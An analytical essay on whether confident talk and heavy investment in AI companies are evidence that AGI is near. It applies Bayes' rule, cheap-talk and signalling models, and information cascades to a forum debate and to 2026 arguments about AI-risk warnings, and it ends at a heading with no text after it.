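# Hype, Investment and the Burden of Proof in Debates About When AGI Will Arrive

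## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build it, and people who follow the field disagree widely about when, or whether, they will succeed. Economists who write about the question often prefer the term *transformative AI*, which means AI with effects on economic growth or human survival at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. In this debate, a *timeline* is a person's probabilities for when AGI will arrive. Someone with a short timeline thinks it will probably come within a few years.

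Much of the disagreement is about the technology itself, but some is about what an outsider should make of the talk and money around it. *Hype* is widespread confident talk about a technology's prospects, whether or not the talk is true, so a forecast can be hype and still be correct. There is plenty of it. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said at a press conference with President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens by quoting him, and argues that the term refers to no particular imminent technology and mostly suits the people raising money on it. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *TIME* that the company would have a system he would count as AGI before the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026).

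The money is usually quoted as a *valuation*, which is the price of one share in a company multiplied by the total number of shares. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* gives valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at the share price that implies the $965 billion valuation.

### The sceptical argument

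People who doubt that AGI is close have a standard answer to all this. In steps, it runs:

1. Many people, including the heads of leading AI companies, say that AGI is near.
2. Investors pay for AI companies as if AI will be hugely valuable.
3. People and markets have often been wrong together.
4. So neither the talk nor the money establishes that AGI is near.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 needs more care, because "hugely valuable" is not the same as "AGI", and commentators disagree about what investors are betting on. In a 2025 lecture reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, described the spending as "truly massive bets" on the premise that AGI is close. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying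 that investors expect an enormous return over a long period, and that "these people are not stupid". Such a return does not require AGI, let alone AGI soon. If Schmidt is right about the investors, their spending is only loosely related to AGI. If they are instead betting on AGI, as Marcus says, their spending does express an opinion about it, and the remaining question is how much weight that opinion deserves.

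Premise 3 rests on the history of bubbles. A bubble is a period in which prices far exceed what long-term fundamentals justify; *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the dot-com boom and the Dutch tulip mania as examples. Such cases show that many people can be wrong at once with their own money at stake, but it is harder to say how often this happens. The journalist James Mackintosh, chairing a panel in Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), pointed out that the historian Charles Kindleberger defined bubbles as the ones that popped, which Mackintosh called "a bit self-fulfilling". A list of popped bubbles leaves out the booms that turned out to be justified, and we would need to count those too to judge the "often" in premise 3.

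None of this undermines the conclusion in step 4, that confidence and investment do not amount to proof. One case in which confident people and eager investors were wrong about the same thing is enough to establish it. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this weak conclusion, including people who expect AGI soon.

The four steps do not establish the strong conclusion that the talk and the money are *no evidence at all*, and that someone who learns of them should therefore leave their timeline exactly where it was. It is easy to draw this conclusion by mistake, and the main dispute is over whether anything else establishes it.

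### An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Both conclusions appear in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, posted on 8 January, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) wrote that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years, and that the stakes justify precautions against even so small a chance. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI, but the commenters switched freely between the two terms.

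An AI researcher who posts as fergusq replied that there was little to no evidence for either technology in the near future. Today's large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, lack abilities that AGI would need, such as noticing what they cannot do and efficiently learning it. Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely than usual in a decade when progress is surprising and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. Expert opinion was thus used from early in the argument as a reason to change one's estimate of the probability.

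On 12 January another commenter, David Mathers, pressed that point, asking why anyone should be close to certain about a hard question when other smart people disagree. In fergusq's view, this was an appeal to authority. He argued that one should weigh the arguments rather than the people who make them, that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim, and that some serious people believing the claim "is not enough evidence". A *burden of proof* is the duty to give reasons for a claim; if that duty isn't met, the other side's position stands. Mathers had already doubted that the burden fell on his side, since AGI is a goal of serious people in the relevant science and they are making some progress. He also thought that refusing to defer at all was plainly a mistake for anyone who wants accurate probabilities. People know they can misjudge other people's arguments, so they should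 assign some probability to having done so.

Ten days later they discussed investment. Mathers expected AI companies to lie to some degree about how fast their models would improve, and also to sincerely overestimate it. He still gave their predictions some weight because the companies are at the cutting edge and keep persuading outsiders to invest large sums. This suggests that those outsiders expect fairly rapid progress, whether or not they expect AGI. He called investment won under heavy scrutiny a credible signal.

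Fergusq rejected Mathers's argument. OpenAI might go bankrupt if it fails to deliver, fergusq said, so its leaders can be expected to say that AGI is close whatever they believe. The investors fergusq had met mostly did not understand the technology, and at sponsored events they gave money to almost any company with qualified staff. Fergusq's example was Lovable, a Swedish startup valued at $6.6 billion whose only product, fergusq said, was a wrapper around another company's language model. These are one person's anecdotes, as fergusq more or less acknowledged, but they are relevant because Mathers's argument depends on the investors being informed.

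A third commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected to the deference itself. Bouchard argued that non-experts should defer to climate scientists because they are an expert community with working methods for producing knowledge, whereas the many smart people who have spent years studying alien UFOs give nobody else a reason to believe in them. Mathers replied that near-term AGI, unlike the supernatural, conflicts with no known science. He granted that it is not obvious whether the forecasts rest on enough real expertise to earn deference, and said only that in his judgement they do. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, from autumn 2026, has since brought the same complaint to a wider audience, objecting to the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best.

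The two claims fergusq made about believers are different. The claim that their belief is "not enough evidence" is the weak conclusion, and Mathers could have agreed with it. The claim that company leaders would call AGI close *whatever they believed* supports the strong conclusion, at least about what companies say.

### Odds, and what counts as evidence

Probability theory has an exact way to put the difference. A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true set against the chance that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

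**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings, and you see a neighbour leaving with an umbrella. She takes it on 80% of days when it later rains and on 20% of days when it stays dry. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. The odds of rain were 1 to 4 before you saw her, and multiplying them by 4 gives 1 to 1, so the chance of rain is now 50%.

In 100 days she carries the umbrella on 16 wet days and 16 dry ones, so it is not proof of rain, and as a forecast it is wrong half the time. Seeing her carry it still raises the chance of rain from 20% to 50%. A sign can be wrong very often and remain good evidence, provided it is more likely to appear when the thing it indicates is true than when it is false. The phrase "often wrong" in premise 3 therefore cannot support the strong conclusion on its own.

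Now suppose the neighbour carries her umbrella every day. The likelihood ratio is 1, and you learn nothing about the weather from seeing her with it. Likewise, the strong conclusion holds if confident talk and heavy investment would be just as probable if AGI were decades away as if it were close. Fergusq's remark about company leaders implies a ratio of 1. Mathers thinks the ratio is higher, because it is hard to raise large sums for something that obviously will not work. Even a ratio of 1 would leave the prior unchanged, so the talk and investment would not count against AGI.

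Doubters do not always treat financial news as uninformative about AGI timelines. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025) treats the signs of a bubble as also "signs of trouble for the imminent AGI narrative", and lists missing profits and the little practical use that business customers get, though AI has advanced a good deal since then. This is consistent with ignoring share prices, since profits and customers are closer to the technology than shareholders' opinions are. Treating a crash as evidence is harder to reconcile with ignoring share prices. In the January exchange, Bouchard asked Mathers how much his forecast would change if an AI bubble popped. A reply in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a forum thread from October 2025, had already noted that if a market collapse should lengthen timelines, rapid growth should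 shorten them for the same reason.

If an AI crash would lower someone's estimate of the chance of AGI, the absence of a crash must raise it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose someone gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance and an AI crash next year a 20% chance, and would lower the AGI estimate to 6% if the crash came. They must then raise it to 11% if no crash comes, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 10% (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 11 = 10). The rise is smaller than the drop because the person already thought a crash was unlikely.

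The reply in that thread also distinguished two roles that money can play. Money is an input to AGI because it pays for chips and researchers, and it may also be a sign that AGI is coming, if investors have noticed something. A crash could delay AGI by cutting funding even if investors had never known anything useful. A doubter can therefore expect a crash to lengthen timelines and still hold that investors' opinions are worthless, but cannot then say that the spending is irrelevant to the date. The person who started the thread argued more narrowly that most of the capital goes into turning language models into products and that it was unclear whether basic research had become any easier to fund. This argument rested on a general impression and on remarks by a few well-known researchers, and the other side pointed to how much OpenAI spends on experiments.

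### What "near" means

We can't judge how strongly any evidence supports the claim that "AGI is near" until someone defines AGI and says how near. People define the term very differently. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender cite, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive ability, according to NDTV. When Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, R&D World reports. Huang and Hassabis could agree on everything current systems do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

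The range of definitions in use is wider still. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article prompted by OpenAI's Astra model, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than today's models need. One speaker's use of the term can also shift. Altman said in late 2025 that "we built AGIs", but in August 2026 he was promising AGI by the end of the year. Anyone counting confident statements about AGI would have to count those two separately.

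The date matters as much. In January 2026 an interviewer reminded Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of his prediction that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He answered that he did not think it would "turn out to be that far off", according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). Anyone can check the original prediction because it gave a date and a standard, but his later answer could fit almost any outcome.

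Claims about AGI can differ in probability even when they share a date and a definition. Someone could take near AGI seriously by believing there is a 1% chance of it within ten years or a 50% chance within three, and Chappell complained that his critics blurred claims like these. Anyone who believes the second must also accept at least a 50% chance within ten years, while someone who believes the first may think AGI this decade very unlikely. In odds, 1% is 1 to 99 and 50% is 1 to 1, so moving from the first to the second takes evidence 99 times more probable if AGI is coming than if it is not. Mathers was defending only the weaker claim. He strongly agreed that AGI would probably not arrive within ten years, and said he would feel very differently about the investors if the argument were over a 50% chance, or even 10%, since people quite often put money into things that will probably fail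 but would pay enormously if they worked.

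## When a claim or an investment counts as evidence

To put a likelihood ratio on the AI boom, you need to estimate how likely such a boom would be if AGI were near and how likely it would be if AGI were far off. Nobody has measured either, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before looking at the money, you give AGI within ten years a 10% chance. If AGI is that close, you'd expect investors to have noticed by now, so you put the chance of a boom at 95%. If it isn't, you still think a boom more likely than not, say 60%, because investors get excited about many technologies and because AI can make money without being AGI. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit these numbers:

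| | Boom | No boom | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI near | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| AGI not near | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Share with AGI near | 15% | 1.4% | 10% |

The boom has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 60, or about 1.6, so it raises the chance of AGI from 10% to about 15%. Without a boom, the ratio would have been 5 to 40, or one eighth, and the chance would have fallen to about 1.4%.

Bouchard made the same point with chess in December 2025. If computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI. But IBM's Deep Blue playing it well in 1996 was not strong evidence *for* imminent AGI, which still hadn't arrived three decades later. Bouchard thinks AI investment is similar. The comparison works because a machine close to AGI would almost certainly play chess, but engineers can also build a program that only plays chess. Likewise, investors would probably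 invest heavily in AI if AGI were near, but they might easily do so even if it weren't.

This asymmetry makes the boom weak but real evidence of near AGI, and it limits how strong that evidence could be. Even if near AGI made a boom certain, the ratio in the example would be only 100 to 60, which would raise 10% to just under 16%. Raising 10% to 50% would take a ratio of 9, so booms would have to happen in at most one in nine worlds without near AGI. Most of the disagreement should therefore be about how likely a boom is when AGI is not near.

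Chappell relied on a similar asymmetry when he argued that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive without early signs of impressive progress first. Decades with such signs must then get more than their share of the probability, because decades without them get almost none. Fergusq answered with a case from the 1840s. Luigi Menabrea had written excitedly about the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine Charles Babbage planned to build, and Ada Lovelace, who translated the article, warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. The first general-purpose digital computer, ENIAC, came about a century later. Chappell replied that Lovelace and Menabrea should still have thought their own decade more likely than most to bring rapid progress, while being perhaps 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle. I think the example fits both views, because a sign can make a very unlikely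 event several times more likely and still leave it very unlikely.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The numbers above combine talk and money, but people have different reasons to discount each. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a listener can learn from such messages. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, the receiver acts on the sender's message, and the two want somewhat different actions. The sender ends up reporting only a rough range in which the truth lies.

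To see why, suppose an AI company knows how close it is to AGI on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants investors to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. If investors took exact figures at face value, every company would add 0.1, and investors would learn to stop trusting the figures. But they can still believe two vague messages, "far" for values below 0.3 and "close" for values above it. Investors then guess the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for "far" and 0.65 for "close". A company exactly at 0.3 wants them to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Companies below 0.3 do better with "far" and those above it do better with "close", so no company gains by switching messages.

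In this example, 70% of companies would say "close", and hearing it raises investors' probability that AGI is close only from 0.5 to 0.65. Hearing "far" would lower it to 0.15. As with the boom, the expected message is weak evidence compared with the unexpected one, so an AI company's admission that AGI was distant would be very informative.

If the company wanted investors to overshoot by 0.25 or more, the border would drop to zero and every company would say "close", so the message would carry no information. Fergusq thinks this has happened with OpenAI, and made the same charge against Microsoft and Google, which could survive without AGI but might see their share prices crash if they said it wasn't coming. Sobel and Crawford showed that messages become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer, so how much to discount a company's claims depends on how much it gains from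 being believed when it is wrong.

Mathers pointed out that the gain is limited because companies have some incentive not to overpromise so badly that nobody ever believes them again. If so, their talk is not pure cheap talk. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, modeled people who can talk freely but can also send messages they are penalized for falsifying. As that penalty shrinks, his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. Mathers's point seems right, but the effect may be small, since a damaged reputation in five years may matter little to a company that needs money this year. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, complained that economists sometimes assume talk is never credible and at other times assume it generally works, and they rejected both assumptions.

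Money can be more convincing than talk because it can act as a *costly signal*, an act too expensive for someone who doesn't believe, or can't deliver, what it conveys. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) provides the standard example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. Suppose a degree adds $100,000 to someone's lifetime pay, and earning it costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort but a weaker student $140,000, because the weaker student has to work harder. Only able students will get the degree, so employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works because of the difference in cost. If the degree cost everyone $60,000, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

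When an AI company raises billions of dollars, its backers, not the company, put up the money, and they would keep it if they secretly expected to lose it. Their investment is therefore good evidence that they sincerely expect a return. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because backers who are sincere but mistaken would invest just as much.

### Copying

A thousand sincere backers are stronger evidence than one if each reached a separate judgement, but they may add little if they followed one another. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which a hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially thinks A is slightly more likely to be better, 51% to 49%, and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second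 person sees this, reasons that the first person's tip cancels out their own, and falls back on the slight initial preference for A. The third person learns nothing from the second, who would have picked A with either tip, and so makes the same choice for the same reason. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Economists call this an *information cascade*: people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often cascades go wrong. Their simplest model, retold here with investors, runs as follows:

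1. Investors decide one at a time whether to back AI companies, which are equally likely to be a good or a bad investment. Each has a private hunch that is right, say, 60% of the time, and sees what earlier investors did but not their hunches.
2. The first investor follows their hunch. Suppose it is favourable, so they invest.
3. The second investor can infer the first one's hunch. If their own is favourable they invest, and if it is unfavourable the two cancel out and they toss a coin.
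4. If both have invested, the third investor invests whatever their own hunch, because the first hunch was certainly favourable and the second probably was.
5. The fourth investor learns nothing from the third and does the same, as does everyone after that.

If each investor's hunch is right 60% of the time, the formula that Bikhchandani and his co-authors derived gives a 37% chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice. If hunches are right 75% of the time, the chance is still 19%. In the 60% case, a long run of investment is 63% likely if the companies are worth backing and 37% likely if they aren't, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.7 however many investors join in. A single investor acting on a hunch alone gives a ratio of 1.5, and ten who all decided separately to invest would give about 58. So to judge how much evidence an AI company's backers provide, we need to know how many of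 them decided independently.

Copying can be a worse problem when the first person to choose is known to be better informed. The second person then copies the first immediately, and the whole crowd's choices reflect only the first person's information. A famous early investor could have this effect on a funding round.

Cascades also break easily, because they rest on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later the share was 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. If AI investment is a cascade, modest bad news could end it, and neither the boom nor the collapse would be much evidence about AGI.

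AI investors may be better placed than the diners for two reasons. First, the simple models allow only a yes or a no, whereas investors can choose how much to put in. Bikhchandani and colleagues note another economist's result that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. Second, investors get public news. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model with 75% accurate hunches, ten public pieces of information spread over a thousand people raise the chance of ending up right from 81% to 98%. AI companies release new models and report their sales, so a completely mistaken belief that people will pay for AI should not last long. But sales figures are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, and a mistaken belief about its timing could survive years of good sales.

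### Evidence you have already counted

Even an informed and independent opinion can add nothing for someone who already has the information behind it. Suppose your neighbour takes her umbrella because she has read the weather forecast. If you haven't read it, seeing the umbrella should make you expect rain, but if you have, you learn only that she read it too. The forecast *screens off* the umbrella, which means that once you know the forecast, the umbrella gives you no further evidence about the weather, because she took it only on the basis of the forecast.

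AI investors may be in the neighbour's position. If they are reacting to published test results and to products that anyone can try, someone who has already weighed the results and tried the products shouldn't raise their estimate again because of the investment. The earlier example would then depend on how likely a boom is *given that the models are this good*. That might be 96% if AGI is near and 95% if it isn't, since investors will fund models like these in either case. The ratio is then about 1.01, and someone who had reached 10% by studying the models would move to 10.1%.

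Screening off is complete only if the investors know nothing that you don't and you have understood the direct evidence correctly. Some backers see unreleased models or private accounts, so the first condition may fail. Mathers doubted the second, because arguments from the direct evidence are so hard to evaluate. He said he was much surer that it is hard to raise large sums for something that obviously won't work than he was of any of those arguments. Fergusq, who works on AI, was more confident about judging the technology, and would have believed the investors if they had provided evidence.

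An investment is stronger evidence for someone who can't assess the technology than for someone who can, so two people may reasonably change their views by different amounts after the same funding round. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) describes a similar difference among employers, extending Spence's signaling model to firms that can partly judge applicants for themselves. In the model, the better-informed firms hire some able workers who skip the costly signal.

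### Money raised under scrutiny

Mathers's main reply to the complaint about incentives was that talking up AGI would be an amazing strategy for a company only if it could fool outsiders with serious money at stake and keep profiting when AGI failed to arrive. He thought this somewhat plausible, but said it would take "a fairly high amount of foolishness" from serious people. He argued that investors have more reason to check the claims than the researchers whom the companies also want to attract. An investor who falls for hype loses money, whereas a researcher who joins a leading lab because of it has probably still made a good career move.

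Mathers argued that if investors put in serious money *only* because they expect a company to achieve something, and do so under heavy scrutiny, their investment is a credible signal that the company eventually will. But he had already given a reason to doubt that investors in AI meet the first condition. In December 2025, replying to a comment on Bouchard's post, he said that high technology valuations don't require even a 10% chance of AGI in the relatively near term, because models that made most office workers much more productive could be worth a fortune. Bouchard agreed. He had looked through analysts' reports and found forecasts of better spreadsheets, online shopping and customer service, but no serious mention of AGI. If investors are backing companies because they expect products like these, their investment is a credible signal about those products rather than about AGI.

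This is also a problem for fergusq, who distrusts OpenAI's leaders because the company might fail without AGI. If its investors need AGI to get their money back, then they *are* betting on AGI, and Mathers said that believing this would significantly raise his own estimate. To discount both the leaders' claims and the investment, fergusq must also argue that the investors can't judge what they are buying.

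Fergusq did make that claim, and also knew of someone who had sold a good-sounding idea for millions with no product, customers or research behind it. There are sensible investors too, fergusq said, but they can do little about the valuation of a private company. Even where they can bet against a company by *shorting* it (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), they may lose heavily if the price rises first. They are more likely to stay away. If so, the money we see comes mostly from optimists, and we'd see plenty of it even if most well-informed people were doubtful.

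Mathers's best answer was that Microsoft and Google employ many people who understand AI, and that they also don't want to find in five years that they wasted their money. He asked whether fergusq was better than they were at judging whether the technology had a non-negligible chance. Fergusq replied that even large companies make stupid mistakes, which is true but applies equally to individual researchers. I think spending by buyers who can judge the technology is the strongest form of the credible-signal argument, although these companies too could be paying for something short of AGI.

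An investor who stands to make a hundred times their money breaks even with a 1% chance of success, so even a pure bet on AGI doesn't show that the investor thinks AGI is likely. Mathers accepted this, and claimed only that few people would take a 1 in 1,000 chance of a big payoff. But whether a credible signal can raise someone's estimate to 1% depends on where they start. With the invented ratio of 1.6, a person who starts at 1 in 1,000 ends up at 0.16%. Reaching 1% takes a ratio of about 10, which means the boom would have to happen less than a tenth of the time if AGI were not near. That is hard to believe when the technology has so many other uses. The investment alone shouldn't bring someone with fergusq's starting point up to Chappell's 1%, though it may reassure someone who was already there.

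### Deference and appeals to authority

Fergusq's objection to relying on smart people's opinions applies to experts as much as to investors. An appeal to authority or popularity is a fallacy when someone offers it as proof or uses it to avoid an argument. For instance, replying "many experts disagree" to fergusq's point about the abilities that current systems lack would not answer it. Such an appeal is also a fallacy when about as many people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. Bouchard pointed out in the comments under Chappell's post that about 1.2 billion people are Hindus, including far more professors and scientists than believe in near-term AGI. Few people outside the religion think those numbers make it more likely to be true, because upbringing explains most of them.

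It is reasonable to defer to other people when their beliefs depend on the truth in some way that yours don't. Mathers said that he could question an expert, and even disagree with them overall, and still move his estimate somewhat towards theirs. Suppose your own analysis gives AGI this decade a 0.1% chance, but you think there is a 10% chance that your analysis is wrong and people who say 5% are right. Your overall estimate should then be about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5), six times what your analysis gave, even though you still think those people are probably mistaken.

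Almost all of the increase comes from the 10%, and Bouchard and Mathers disagree mainly about that figure. Bouchard would put it far above 10% for climate scientists and close to zero for UFO believers. Bouchard places AGI forecasters nearer the UFO believers, partly because nobody can refute them. If someone gives AGI a 2% chance this decade and it doesn't arrive, they can still say that 2% was right. This is a fair criticism of any single forecast, but we can check someone who makes many by counting how often their 2% events happen. Mathers supported some deference by citing several well-known AI researchers outside the companies, including some who are often quoted as sceptics but have guessed that AGI is only ten or twenty years away.

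Deferring also leaves other people with less information. Bouchard noted that if forecasters all kept adjusting towards the average forecast, the average would get worse, and Banerjee showed the same thing with the restaurants. If the second diner had followed their own tip, the third would have known about it and gone to B, and so would everyone else. Mathers is probably right that refusing to defer makes a person less accurate, but a researcher like fergusq who refuses gives everyone else an independent opinion to count. Forecasters can keep most of both benefits by publishing both the estimate they reached alone and the one they reached after listening to others.

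## What people with a stake in AI companies say

The people building AI see more of the evidence about AGI than anyone else, but they also gain more than most from being believed. The head of an AI company has to persuade investors, recruits and customers that the next few years will be extraordinary. Fergusq complained that such a person would say AGI was close whether or not it was. Even if they were slightly more likely to say so when it was true, their claim would be weak evidence. If they'd say it 95% of the time when AGI was close and 90% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, and a listener who had put the chance that AGI was close at 10% should raise it only to about 10.5%.

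The arithmetic is easy to accept, but it is harder to find out whether a particular executive would say it regardless. People argued about that in newspapers as well as on forums in autumn 2026. Most of the arguments were about warnings that AI could kill everyone, which complicates matters because a warning of danger isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Fear as a sales pitch

The row began on 8 September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, puts Coxon's own estimate at about 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that his own estimate was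 above 10% within a decade. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then called for a slowdown.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who co-founded the online education company Coursera, thinks companies have three motives for talking about AI ending the world, NDTV Profit (2026) reports. Such talk attracts publicity, and it persuades investors that the technology must be very powerful. It also helps firms that have spent billions on training models get regulators to block the free models that compete with theirs. Economists call this *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Ng does think safety needs engineering work, which he compares to the long process of making aeroplanes safer.

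In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that even sincere warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to, because customers will assume that a technology able to end civilization can handle their email. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise sees stories of rogue AI as a way to get press and impress investors, and doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where the technology is going. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) argues that hinting a breakthrough is close also brings in money for companies that don't yet make a profit. Its best example is Altman, who warned electricity utilities about AI attacks on the grid while pitching OpenAI's products to them.

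Serazio's version is the hardest to refute, but it weakens the warnings the least. If a warning helps sales even when the speaker believes it, we can't use its effect on sales to judge whether the speaker believes it. A critic has to show that the speaker would have given the warning whether or not they believed it.

### Alexander's three tests

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied in October that all of these stories are clearly false. He offered three tests: whether people without a stake say the same things, whether the leaders said them before they had companies, and whether the supposed plot would benefit the companies.

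Alexander finds that people without a financial stake in AI companies are no less worried than people with one, which suggests that money doesn't explain the warnings. In one 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, have campaigned about the danger since 2023. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until he resigned that year to speak more freely.

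This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger as marketing, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Alexander also quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who gave a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Someone could agree with that and still not expect human-level AI until 2090. People with a stake do stand out on timing, since company heads have usually given earlier dates for AGI than academic researchers who share their worries.

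Some warnings do imply a timeline. Anyone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years must see at least a 10% chance that AI capable of doing so will arrive in that time. If they think such an AI would kill everyone only one time in four, they must put the chance of its arrival at 40%. Hubinger's warning therefore commits him to a fairly short timeline, while Christiano's "50/50" implies nothing about timing.

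Alexander's evidence on what leaders said earlier is mostly about Amodei. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a debate about the risks of superintelligence, the transcript of which is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations would cooperate on safety. O'Connell is a useful witness to the same period because he didn't believe what he heard. Just over a decade ago, he spent months in San Francisco, London and Oxford listening to people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity without very specific safeguards. He writes that AI was then "basically an abstract notion", so there was much less to sell.

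That history makes it hard to believe that Amodei is making up his fear. The case for Altman's sincerity is weaker, because his early warnings date from 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. But even Amodei's early record is evidence only that he has been sincere about the danger since 2013, and he could still be slanting his forecasts of when it will come. The people O'Connell met were talking about what AI would eventually do, and Amodei made his best-known forecasts for the late 2020s while he was running Anthropic.

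Finally, Alexander argues that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Events after Coxon resigned give him some support. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger Zvi, describes polls in which the heads of AI companies were less popular than politicians and nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Zvi also notes that AI companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, mostly through workplace culture but sometimes by withholding permission, though they would have little reason to do so if they regarded such talk as advertising.

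Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, because a company can fear its product and still want rules that suit it. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asking whether a few dominant firms should write the safety rules for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected that companies that want to slow down can simply do so. Amodei answers that competition law might treat a joint slowdown as collusion, so the companies need at least a waiver.

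A leak in October showed that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress. Zvi writes in *AI #191* that the draft resembled a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, but was weaker. This counts against Ng's third motive, since a firm trying to crush small competitors with regulation would presumably want heavier rules. It is still awkward for Anthropic, because the law it proposed was weaker than its public warnings.

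Showing that a plan is foolish doesn't show that nobody is following it. The argument also doesn't rule out Salon's simpler suspicion, because it isn't foolish to tell investors that a breakthrough is close when doing so takes little effort and may bring in billions.

Critics of AI safety warnings have incentives too, so a reader who ignores everyone with a stake has to ignore their reassurances as well. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated are promoting the claim that safety warnings are a plot. Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, which would lose chip sales in a slowdown, when he called the warnings "cheap" and "made up". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, but Alexander points out that he runs a $3 billion AI company.

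### People who gave up money

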